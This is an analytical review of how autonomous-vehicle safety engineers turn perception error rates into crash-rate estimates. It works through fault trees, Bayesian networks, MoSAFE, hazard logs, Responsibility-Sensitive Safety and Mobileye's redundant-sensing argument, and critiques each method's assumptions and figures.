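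Dai and Kantarci, at the University of Ottawa, first tried the conversion on a tree with a collision at the top and 29 basic events below. They set the total at 100 FIT, or 100 failures per billion hours, and randomly divided it among the basic events. Perception contributed the most, at 46.06 FIT, compared with 18.93 for external factors such as weather and cyberattacks, 18.85 for decision-making and 16.16 for motion control.

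This ranking mostly reflects how finely the tree divides each branch. Perception has eight basic events that can each cause a collision alone, and their rates add up to 46.06 FIT. Decision-making and motion control have three each, and external factors have four. The average rate per event is higher for decision-making than for perception (6.3 FIT against 5.8). Splitting "incorrect path planning" into several events would have raised decision-making's share of the total without any change to the car.

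The results also look more precise than they are. Dai and Kantarci give misclassification a rate of 6.56 ± 0.454 FIT. The margin comes from repeating the calculation more than ten times, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty about the rate itself, which began as a random number. They also confirmed that the tree and the network gave the same collision probability, 0.001 over 10,000 hours, but this checks only the conversion, not the inputs. They offer the rates as targets for designers, and they acknowledge that they use the 100 FIT limit only notionally, because it was meant for random hardware failures. Targets don't have to be measured, but a ranking based on them is not a finding about real cars.

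### Weather and occlusion in the Ottawa thesis

The second case in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) uses more data, and its top event is a failure of object detection. The tree has ten basic events, including adverse weather, occlusion (another object blocking the view), unfamiliar object types and sensor errors. Camera and lidar errors share an AND gate, but any of the other eight events can cause the failure alone. In the network, Dai added arrows from weather and occlusion to missed objects, and gave each of these two conditions four states.

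The starting probabilities came from published literature, expert judgement and tests of PointPillars, a neural network for 3D object detection, on the public KITTI driving recordings. Dai then set the top event to "failed" and used the Bayesian network to update the other probabilities. The last column of the table below follows from the other two by Bayes' theorem. For weather, it is (1 − 0.4576) / (1 − 0.3778) = 0.87, or 13% below average.

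| Basic event | Probability beforehand | Probability given a detection failure | Failure rate when it is absent, against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.50% | 58.72% | 18% lower |
| Adverse weather | 37.78% | 45.76% | 13% lower |
| Limits of the sensor fusion algorithm | 18.02% | 23.89% | 7% lower |
| Missed object | 12.81% | 17.30% | 5% lower |
| Ghost | 6.07% | 7.91% | 2% lower |

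Dai concludes that occlusion and weather contribute most, and the last column supports that order. The figures of 58.72% and 45.76% are the probabilities that each condition was present when detection failed, and both conditions were common to begin with. They are not shares of the failures, so they can add up to more than 100%. The starting value for weather is odd, since Dai specifies a system designed for clear daytime weather.

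An OR gate is wrong for weather because it implies that adverse weather always causes a detection failure. With these figures, detection would then fail 83% of the time (0.3778 / 0.4576), which is too often for any usable detector. Adverse weather makes failure more likely but not certain, and a table of intermediate probabilities can express this.

Dai acknowledges in the thesis that the probability tables rest mainly on expert assumptions or hypothetical rates, because public data is lacking, and that different experts would give different values. Dai proposes adding variables that represent competing opinions, testing how much the result changes, and later replacing the guesses with field data and perception logs. The sensitivity test can be done now and would show which guesses matter, but not which expert is right. The tables can also be too large to fill from test data. A variable with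 eight yes-or-no causes and two four-state causes needs a table of 4,096 rows, and few of those combinations will occur often enough in testing to estimate their probabilities.

### Error sequences as leaves

Neither Ottawa network represents time. Dai leaves that to future work with dynamic Bayesian networks, which can link a variable to its own earlier values. MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) includes time in the leaves of the fault tree. Each leaf is a pattern of errors over a whole manoeuvre, such as "at least 19 missed frames during the approach", which engineers derive by working backwards from a dangerous behaviour of the car.

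The method's main example is a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The other vehicle is 117.5 metres ahead, and the car should stop five metres behind it. The planner continually calculates the braking it needs as

speed² / (2 × (distance − 5 m)),

which at the start is a gentle 1 m/s². If nothing goes wrong, the car stops after 15 seconds.

The dangerous behaviour is an interruption, in which the car stops braking and may even accelerate, as if the road were empty. A brief interruption is harmless because the planner makes up for it by braking harder afterwards, up to a limit of 8 m/s². MoSAFE finds how long is too long by looking for the worst case, using a theorem that a single interruption can always do more damage than several with the same total length. In one example, two interruptions totalling four seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, but a single badly timed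 one of 2.39 seconds has the same effect. The shortest dangerous interruption comes late, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about eight metres from the other vehicle.

| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Worst severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
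| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The engineers then work back through the software one module at a time. The planner brakes only for objects on its list, so each time step in which the other vehicle is missing from the list adds one step of interruption. At ten steps a second, a collision requires at least 19 such steps out of the 150 in the approach. The tracker, which comes before the planner, links detections from frame to frame and keeps an object on the list through a few missed frames. It can bridge some of the detector's misses and never adds any, so a collision also requires at least 19 missed frames from the detector. This leaf is conservative because it also counts harmless patterns, such as 19 isolated misses that the tracker would bridge.

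The derivation stops at the detector because nobody can write down exactly how a neural network will respond to every image. Engineers instead measure in tests how often the pattern occurs, separately for different vehicle types, poses, roads and weather. They don't need to know why the detector failed on a particular image, which is often impossible to establish.

The choice of leaf makes a large difference. Suppose a detector misses 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, about one approach in 5,000 would have 19 or more missed frames. If the detector instead missed one vehicle in 20 in every frame and never missed the others, its frame miss rate would still be 5%, but one approach in 20 would be dangerous. An ordinary leaf with a 5% miss rate would be the same for both detectors.

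MoSAFE also handles errors of degree. If the car consistently brakes 14% less than it should, the planner compensates and the car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. Even a 50% shortfall uses up less than two metres of the five-metre gap. Engineers can therefore set a tolerance and include only larger errors as a leaf in the tree. In a fuller version of the tree, dangerous braking results either from too many missed frames or from too low an estimate of the car's own speed. The developers add the two probabilities because in their system the errors are independent and both are rare. With redundant sensors, the tree would need a leaf for simultaneous misses by camera and lidar, which engineers would have to measure directly.

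The developers tested the result on real driving software in a detailed simulator, after adjusting the model to that car. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. In the simulator, 23 caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one every time. The model was conservative mainly because it assumed the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the interruption. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on a desktop computer, and a search without the model would have needed far more. The developers then replaced the model's limit with the simulator's limit of 24 frames. That choice calls for caution, because 100 runs without a collision show only that collisions after 23 missed frames are rarer than about 3%, and only for interruptions at the moment the model identified as the worst.

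The developers also tried the approach on merging vehicles, traffic that stops hard and failure to yield at a stop sign. They expect it to be difficult where planners have complicated logic or people behave unpredictably, and propose simulation for those cases. The backward derivation doesn't work for a system made mainly of neural networks, because the signals between its parts have no meaning an engineer could specify.

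### Hazard logs tied to fault trees

A team must keep such trees up to date after building them. *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), a conference presentation by the safety company Edge Case Research, proposes attaching them to a hazard log. The log, modelled on the US military's system safety standard, lists each hazard with the accidents it could lead to, its initial, current and target risk, the countermeasures and their tests, and the formal acceptance of the remaining risk. Each entry has its own fault tree, and the probability at the top of the tree determines the entry's risk rating.

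An entry in the log might read "does not yield to a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars". Its tree would have leaves for late detection, a wrong prediction and weak braking. The log then shows how the failure could happen and how likely it is, and a reviewer can trace the risk rating to particular leaves and their data. The proposal mainly covers how the system responds to its surroundings and leaves most internal faults to ISO 26262 work.

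Each leaf holds a histogram instead of a single rate. Engineers define a limit for each leaf, such as the distance by which the system must detect a pedestrian, and record the time between violations in simulation and on the road. A computer repeatedly draws a value from each leaf's histogram and combines the values through the gates, which gives a spread of probabilities for the top event. Rare failures of one part might come in clusters separated by long gaps, and a histogram preserves that pattern where an average would hide it. But the proposal's AND formula still multiplies its inputs, so histograms alone don't account for rain that affects two leaves at once.

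After each software release, engineers can collect new histograms and recalculate the risk. Once the cars are in service, they keep comparing fleet data with the figures behind the approval. The measure for this is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two histograms are identical and grows as they differ:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q),

where p is the share of field data in each bar and q is the share in simulation. If 20% of the gaps between violations are under an hour on the road but only 10% in simulation, and all the rest are longer, D is about 0.04. Engineers would investigate the leaves with the largest values first. Edge Case Research concedes that there is no established way to decide which value is safe.

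The company also proposes thresholds on individual measurements, each linked to a claim in the safety case. If the rate of late detections exceeds its threshold, the linked claim may no longer hold, and engineers can respond before anyone is hurt. This early warning is probably the proposal's greatest practical benefit, because late detections happen often enough to count, while deaths are too rare. But the presentation reports no results from a fleet, so it is unknown how early the warnings would come.

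### Missing causes and doubtful numbers

New data can update a fault tree's existing leaves, but it can't add one that nobody thought of. In Tempe, for example, leaves for missed frames would not have captured the problem. MoSAFE could in principle include patterns of wrong predictions, but an engineer would first have had to consider that changing an object's label erases its track. Edge Case Research lists the quality of the trees and unknown triggering conditions among its open problems.

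MoSAFE reserves part of the permitted crash rate for situations that the analysis has overlooked, and suggests estimating that share from established catalogues of traffic scenarios. This is better than assuming that the analysis is complete, but the estimate is only as good as the catalogue, and one compiled from ordinary traffic may lack the same rare cases that the analysis missed. Fleet monitoring is therefore also needed, because a dangerous event that fits no branch of any fault tree is direct evidence of a gap.

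Even when engineers have measured a leaf's error rate, that rate can be wrong under other conditions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tests whether a lidar detector meets its performance target under each triggering condition separately. The result is "not determined" when there is too little data to decide. Engineers then treat the condition as unverified and either record more independent data or ask for a different share of the vehicle's error budget.

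A detector could also use a different confidence threshold in rain, but the car would then need a rain signal, whose errors would use up part of the same budget. A single threshold that passes in every condition avoids this. But a pass applies only to the detector, because tracking, sensor fusion and planning also affect whether its errors lead to dangerous behaviour.

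## Calculating crash rates from perception error rates

To set a target for a detector, engineers need to know how often its errors lead to collisions. In the simplest calculation,

crashes per hour = misses per hour × probability that a miss leads to a crash.

Tests on recorded data can supply the first factor. The second depends on the surrounding traffic, how long the miss lasts and how the planner reacts, and published calculations of it differ by a factor of thousands.

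### Missed cars on German motorways

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) works through the calculation for a car following other cars on German motorways. MTBF is the mean time between failures, which here are collisions. The researchers, from Intel and the driving-technology company Mobileye, wanted at most one collision with severe or fatal injuries per million hours. Human drivers on these motorways had about one per 130,000 hours in 2019.

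They count a miss only if it makes the planner treat an unsafe gap as safe, which happens when the perceived distance is longer than the safe distance and the real distance is shorter. The safe distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the room a car needs to brake in time. They leave out planning errors because they assume that the planner always obeys RSS. They also leave out ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there, because at 130 km/h a ghost would lead to a severe collision only if it caused a full second of hard braking with the next car less than 20 metres behind.

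They then estimated how much of the time a miss would matter, using highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. They called a situation dangerous if the car ahead was braking, or if the following car could reach it within five seconds. The table shows the result, and its last column is the product of the other two.

| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous situations | Contribution |
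|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100 to 130 | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130 to 180 | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 19.9% |

The last step assumes that a miss in a dangerous situation always causes a collision and that misses are no more common there than elsewhere. The crash rate is then 0.199 times the miss rate. A limit of one crash per million hours therefore allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour of driving, or one every 200,000 hours. The paper's main figure, a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, is a looser version of this limit. Because it is a rate per hour, it can't be compared with a miss rate per frame or per pedestrian.

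The limit is hard to verify. Under the rule of three, which requires event-free driving for three times the target interval, a developer would need 600,000 hours of representative driving without a severe miss, compared with three million hours without a crash for the finished car. Traffic in which a miss is harmless therefore reduces the testing only fivefold, unless developers can test redundant channels separately.

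Oboril and colleagues also calculated a crash rate from a detector's errors. They tested PointPillars, the lidar detector that Dai also used, on 1.4 hours of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft, because no public motorway dataset was large enough. PointPillars had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They treated every frame as a new situation, which gives 12.1 misses per hour and a severe collision about every 25 minutes. Counting the three misses as three events would give a severe collision every 2.3 hours.

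Neither figure describes a real product, because the detector was an academic one working alone and the researchers assumed that every missed car was standing still while their own car drove at the speed limit. Three events are also compatible with true rates from about 0.4 to 6 per hour. But the gap between the two figures shows how much depends on how long a miss lasts, which the model leaves out. The three misses lasted about 1.1 seconds on average. In MoSAFE's example of a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 54 km/h, no interruption shorter than 1.97 seconds caused a collision.

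### Masking by harmless traffic

Researchers at Intel and City, University of London also modelled how a car's situation changes over time. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) simulated a car moving at random between five states: normal driving, a hazard detected at once, a hazard overlooked, a hazard detected late, and an accident. They took the timing from highD data on traffic at 100 to 130 km/h, where a new hazard arose after about 18 seconds of normal driving and lasted about four seconds.

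If perception overlooked one hazard in 10,000, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving would be almost 2%. By a rough calculation, the car would meet 1.5 million hazards in that time and overlook about 150 of them. Perception would therefore fail about once every 60 hours, but an accident would happen only about once every half a million hours. Popov and colleagues conclude that perception need not be as reliable as the whole vehicle, because many of its errors occur in harmless traffic and don't lead to accidents.

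The principle is sound, but harmless traffic explains little of this result, because all 150 oversights happened during hazards. They rarely led to accidents because the researchers had set the probability of an accident after an overlooked hazard at roughly 1 in 9,000, without data to support it. Oboril and colleagues had in effect set it at 1. For a target of one crash per million hours, the City model's figures allow perception to overlook a hazard about every 110 hours, while the motorway model allows one severe miss in a dangerous situation per million hours. Part of the difference arises because the motorway model counts only misses that could cause a severe collision. The rest comes from the assumed chance of avoiding a crash after a miss, which neither group measured.

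The City model is a poor test of whether the duration of an oversight matters, because the researchers fixed the probability of an accident in advance, whatever the duration. Raising the average duration from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds therefore had no visible effect on safety. The experiments in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) suggest that duration does matter. When the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of the motorway runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the reappearing car as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The runs were deliberately difficult, so the percentage does not apply to ordinary traffic, but it is far higher than one in 9,000.

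A more robust finding is that even very rare failures to respond properly to correctly detected hazards make an accident likely. If the response failed only once in a million hazards, the probability of an accident over 9,100 hours rose to about 80%, because the car has to respond correctly to almost all of the 1.5 million hazards. Leaving planning errors out of the motorway model therefore looks risky.

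### Proving a car safe or unsafe from separate statistics

When data is missing, engineers can assume the worst case. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* with an imaginary car that drives at constant speed along a single-lane road with occasional stationary objects. The car repeatedly estimates the distance to the nearest object and brakes fully when an estimate falls below a threshold. This threshold is longer than the braking distance, so perception has several chances to trigger the brakes in time. The car hits the object only if all of these estimates are too long. False detections are harmless because nobody is driving behind the car.

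Expected collisions per kilometre equal the number of objects per kilometre multiplied by the probability of hitting each one. Suppose road statistics show fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre, and tests show that the last estimate before the braking point is too long in fewer than 0.001 of approaches. The car then has fewer than 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre, or fewer than one per 100,000 km. If each of the two claims holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

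Meeting the perception limit of 0.001 is sufficient for the car to meet its target. This holds however errors in successive frames are related, because the estimates can't all be wrong more often than the last one is wrong.

A necessary condition is useful for showing that a car is unsafe, because if perception fails the condition, the car cannot meet its target. To derive one, Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that errors in successive frames are independent, which is the most favourable case they consider realistic.

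The two conditions can be far apart. In an invented example, perception has six chances, and each estimate is too long with the same probability p. The sufficient condition is that p is below 0.001. The necessary condition is that p⁶ is below 0.001, so p must be below about 0.32. A detector with an error rate between 0.1% and 32% meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, and engineers can tell whether it is good enough only by measuring how its errors cluster.

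If the detector is good enough to meet the sufficient condition, this method needs far less testing than driving the finished car. For a target of one collision per million kilometres, the researchers calculate that about 16,000 detection tests and 26,500 km of road observations can be enough for 90% confidence. Reaching the same confidence with the finished car would take about 2.3 million kilometres of driving without a collision. The smaller figures assume that the true error probability and object density are each half the permitted value, which gives each data set at least an 80% chance of proving its claim. A developer can also reuse the road statistics when the detector changes.

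The saving depends on testing the detector on objects like those on the road, because a detector that finds pale boxes in a laboratory may still miss dark tyres. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also concede that for a black-box system, brute-force testing may be the only way to find rare combinations of conditions that make it fail.

### Dividing a target between distances and sensors

The imaginary car has one perception system and one kind of obstacle. In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to derive requirements for a more realistic car with a camera and a lidar. They started from an acceptable risk of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, based on US accident rates.

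They first split the target across distance ranges. They added misses to simulated car-following scenarios based on highD, with RSS as the driving policy, and counted how often collisions followed. An optimiser then chose limits that kept the total risk within the target while minimising the test distance the developer would need to cover. For misses lasting one second, the limit is 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ per hour within 25 metres and 1.56 × 10⁻³ per hour between 175 and 200 metres, about 300 times higher. They handled position errors separately. If the speed difference at impact must not exceed 50 km/h, a car at 130 km/h behind one at 80 km/h may misjudge the distance by up to 17 metres.

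They used the Shapley value to divide a requirement between the camera and lidar detectors. This rule from game theory shares a joint result among players according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. In an invented example, a camera alone would prevent 40 crashes, a lidar alone 80, and both together 100. The camera adds 40 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 30. The lidar adds 80 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is 70.

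The study treated each detector's misses, ghosts and position accuracy as the "players". The researchers replaced growing proportions of each detector's errors with correct answers, fed the results to tracking software and fitted a linear model to the changes in the tracker's output. Lidar misses had nearly eight times as much influence on the tracker's misses as camera misses did. The researchers therefore set a stricter limit on the lidar's miss rate (3.49% on a normalised scale) than on the camera's (9.67%).

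Splitting the requirements by distance is useful, but the sensor limits are not ready for a safety case. The requirement for objects 25 to 50 metres away is 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, or one miss in 170,000 hours. Yu and colleagues then use the same number as a limit on the share of missed frames. At ten frames a second, that would allow a missed frame every 4.7 hours. Their final check found a rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴, which they report as a pass although it is more than 20 times the limit. They also leave joint failures of the camera and lidar to future work. The Shapley values can still help a team decide which detector to improve first.

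### Confusion matrices and model checking

A self-driving car repeatedly observes and acts, so an early error can change the effect of a later one. A probabilistic model checker can handle such sequences. This program calculates how likely a system is to meet a stated requirement, given its possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. For perception, engineers can take the probabilities from a confusion matrix, a table most developers already produce that shows how often a detector gives each label to each type of object.

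*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) applies this to a car that must stop just before a pedestrian on the pavement. The paper divides the road into cells. The car moves up to ten cells per step and can change its speed by one cell per step. In its example, perception labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15 and as empty pavement with probability 3/15. The car slows down for a pedestrian or an object but speeds up if the pavement seems empty.

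A car that starts at top speed has just enough room to stop. It must therefore avoid the label "empty" in the first nine steps and recognise the pedestrian in the tenth, which has a probability of

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09.

A car whose detector is right two-thirds of the time stops correctly only 9% of the time. (The paper prints 0.895, a misplaced decimal point.)

The calculation draws a new label at each step, independently of the last. If the detector instead kept its first label throughout the approach, the car would stop correctly 67% of the time. Assuming independence makes the car look worse here because the car needs a usable label at every step, but better in the Sensmetry example, where one good estimate is enough. Engineers therefore have to check whether the assumption is optimistic or cautious for their own planner.

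Badithela and colleagues also varied the detector's recall (the share of real pedestrians it finds) and its precision (the share of reported pedestrians that are real). Raising recall while lowering precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop unnecessarily. They required the car to avoid both missed and unnecessary stops, so maximising recall or precision alone could not meet their requirements.

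Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used real test data from an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. They built confusion matrices from 11,108 images and added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The check accepted 82.1% of the images, and on those the network's accuracy in judging the aircraft's heading rose from 70% to 76%. The model checker therefore calculated a lower probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway.

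When the check rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after too many rejections in a row. The model gives each new image the same 17.9% chance of rejection, so ten rejections in a row would happen about three times in 100 million. But in fog, the tenth image would probably be as bad as the first. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that samples are independent and conditions don't change. They also calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but two hours of computing was not enough to do this for more than four time steps.

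In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) account for the uncertainty by giving each transition in the model a range of probabilities instead of a single value. They prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability. They tested the method on automatic braking, including a driving-simulator test with YOLO11, a current object detector. These ranges are a better basis for a safety argument than single estimates, provided the data behind them represents the roads where the car will drive.

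### When errors depend on the situation

A single miss rate is an average over the conditions in the test data. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* notes that none of the earlier work it reviews on performance targets examines whether a detector that meets its target in one condition also meets it in another. The motorway calculation depends on the detector performing similarly across roads, since it combines the traffic on German motorways with a detector's errors on other roads.

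Engineers can instead use a separate error rate for each driving condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives each scenario its own model of perception errors. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extends the City group's work to distinguish junctions from the roads between them, and driving above 15 m/s from slower driving. Safety varied between these conditions. But each division leaves less data for estimating each rate, and Oboril and colleagues recommend fewer, broader categories when data is scarce. Conditions can also change after approval, so *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that checks the calculated guarantees against data from the setting where the system will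 operate.

A more serious problem is that perception may fail most often when failure is most dangerous. Dense traffic hides vehicles, and spray lengthens braking distances and blinds sensors. Popov and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a hazardous environment may be especially hard to perceive, but they don't model this effect.

In the motorway model, if misses were ten times as frequent in dangerous situations as in harmless ones, and the overall miss rate stayed the same, crashes would be 3.6 times as frequent as calculated. Even if every miss happened in a dangerous situation, the crash rate would be only five times the calculated rate, because such situations make up a fifth of the time. If they made up only a thousandth of the time, the crash rate could be up to 1,000 times the calculated rate. Evidence that errors are unrelated to danger is therefore more important when a safety argument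 relies more on masking.

The way developers score detectors can hide this connection. A detector that misses pedestrians only at five metres can get the same score as one that misses the same number only at 100 metres. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that two standard measures, mean average precision and the nuScenes detection score, do not depend on an object's distance from the car. In tests reported in *EPSM* (2025), the standard detection measures averaged above 0.95. A score that accounted for danger averaged about 0.7 and fell as low as 0.02, because perception sometimes missed highly critical objects.

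Weighting errors by distance is a simple improvement, but it ignores whether a nearby pedestrian is walking toward the car or away from it. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead rates a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and a persistent false detection by how much it would slow the car unnecessarily. Another option is to run the planner twice, once with the detected objects and once with the true ones, and compare its decisions. Any such score still needs a test of whether it predicts crashes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests its own metric by comparing it with collision rates in a simulator where the car reacts to what it perceives.

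## Mobileye's redundant sensing and the assumption of independence

A developer who works backwards from a crash target usually arrives at a perception error rate too low to measure. Mobileye, the Israeli company whose engineers helped to build the motorway model, avoids measuring that rate directly. It puts several perception systems in one car, tests each against a higher failure rate that can be measured, and multiplies their failure rates to estimate the car's. This estimate is accurate only if the systems fail independently of one another.

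In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from a human rate of about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They assume that society will accept machines only at a thousandth of that rate, 10⁻⁹ per hour, a figure inspired by airbags and aviation standards. Demonstrating that rate through test driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles.

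They therefore treat planning and perception differently, and want a proof for the planner but statistics for perception. Engineers can test perception on recordings, because whether a car was there is a matter of fact. Recordings are much less useful for testing a planner, because other drivers react to what the car does. The researchers also distrust simulation. A simulator that is accurate for one planner may be wrong for a new one that occasionally confuses human drivers with an odd manoeuvre, if the simulator doesn't model their confusion.

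### A proof for the planner

The proof uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the braking-distance rules that the motorway model also assumes. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time it may accelerate by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. B is the hardest braking that it expects from the car in front.

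Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s² (invented values). The rear car covers 15.25 metres while responding and 80.1 metres while braking, and the front car needs 56.25 metres to stop. The safe gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's, about 39 metres.

When the gap shrinks to this limit, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for the worst that can happen in the meantime, so the cars don't touch. Since the gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, a car that always follows the rule never hits the one in front. In heavier traffic, the planner calculates a separate limit for each road user and obeys the strictest.

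Other rules cover cutting in, right of way, hidden areas and evasive manoeuvres. A pedestrian standing in a residential street, for example, might set off in any direction. If she takes half a second to respond and can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², the car must be able to stop at least 50 cm from her.

RSS sets limits on what people could reasonably do instead of predicting what they will do. This would have been useful in Tempe, where Uber's software needed a stable label to predict the pedestrian's path. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that when an object's label keeps changing, a car using RSS can plan for the worst case across everything the object might be. This is plausible for someone already in the road, but it helps less with someone on the pavement beside a fast road, because RSS lets the car plan as if that person will stay there.

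The proof holds only if these assumptions are correct. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap in the example rises to 50 metres, and a car following at 39 metres may hit it. Allowing for a front car that stops instantly would require a gap of 95 metres, which is impractical in dense traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. In late 2019 the standards body IEEE set up a working group on such assumptions, chaired by Intel, which then owned Mobileye.

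EE Times reported that early reactions from academics were largely favourable, but it also asked whether safety and assigning fault are the same thing. Some observers thought the model was a way of avoiding liability. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, replied that it answers a basic question about what safety means and that autonomous cars would "remain a science project" without it, according to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018).

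Mobileye sets its driving policy a goal of "zero events", meaning that the car never causes an accident. But under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car is responsible only if it failed to make the required response. If the car in front brakes harder than the maximum rate RSS assumes, and the follower hits it despite responding correctly, the follower has not caused an event, though its passengers may be hurt. One rule does require the car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. Still, the goal describes compliance with rules, and only regulators' choice of parameters connects it to the number of people injured.

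### Two votes out of three

Even a perfect planner will drive into a car that perception doesn't detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three perception subsystems, built separately on different technologies. Each classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the system uses the majority result.

The vote misses a danger only if at least two of the three subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, and the misses are independent, both subsystems in a given pair miss with probability at most p². There are three possible pairs, so the vote misses with probability at most 3p².

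Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't assume full independence. They introduce a constant c, such that for any two subsystems

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(first misses) × P(second misses).

Each pair then contributes at most cp², so the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to ghosts that would make the car brake hard for no reason, so the probability of either kind of error is at most 6cp². If c is 1, two subsystems fail together no more often than they would by chance, and if c is 100, they do so up to 100 times as often. If the subsystems always fail on the same occasions, c is 1/p and the vote is no better than a single subsystem.

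With c = 1 and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, p can be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one error in 77,000 hours. This is the source of the claim that about 10⁵ hours of recordings can replace 10⁹. By the rule of three, showing that a subsystem meets this rate with 95% confidence takes about 230,000 hours without an error. If c were 100, each subsystem's error rate would have to be ten times lower and the test ten times longer, because the required hours grow with the square root of c. The test would then take about 2.3 million hours, still far less than a billion.

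So the method tolerates some dependence, provided engineers know how much. They can't learn this from the same recordings, just as 1,000 encounters weren't enough to establish it for Werling and colleagues' three sensors. After 230,000 hours without a joint miss, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is no lower than the limit for each subsystem alone.

The 2017 paper argues for a low c but gives no measured value. Radar works well in bad weather, which causes trouble for cameras, but it can be confused by metal objects, which cameras handle well. Fog affects cameras and lidar in different ways, since a camera tends to miss objects and lidar tends to report reflections from droplets as ghost objects. If these ghosts make the car drive slowly in fog, unnecessary braking does less harm.

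These are good reasons to expect some diversity, but they don't cover every case. For example, a pedestrian in a wet black coat at night reflects little light to either the camera or the lidar.

### Two channels and a product of hours

Mobileye then settled on two channels, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar. Each channel builds its own complete model of the surroundings, whereas most developers combine all their sensors into one model. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes how the company ran two separate test fleets to show that either channel could drive a car alone. Each channel also has some internal redundancy. For instance, the camera channel finds vehicles both by their appearance and by triangulating between cameras.

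In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua compares the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone. The chance that both crash at once is probably the product of their separate chances of crashing. To explain why the company wants such low rates, he puts the human record at one accident with injuries per 50,000 hours and imagines 100,000 robotaxis that each drive five hours a day. If the cars were ten times safer than human drivers, the fleet would have one such accident every day. If they were 1,000 times safer, with one accident per 50 million hours, it would have one about every quarter.

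The 50,000 hours is a rough estimate. Shashua gets it by dividing 3.2 trillion miles a year by six million accidents and assuming an average speed of 10 mph. Spencer (2021), in *Intel outlines AV limits of perception*, quotes him reaching the same number by assuming an average of 20 mph and that the robot is at fault in half the crashes.

Weast gives the best-known version of the multiplication. If the camera channel has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, and so does the radar and lidar channel, the two fail together once in 100 million hours. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says the system can therefore be validated with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of hundreds of millions.

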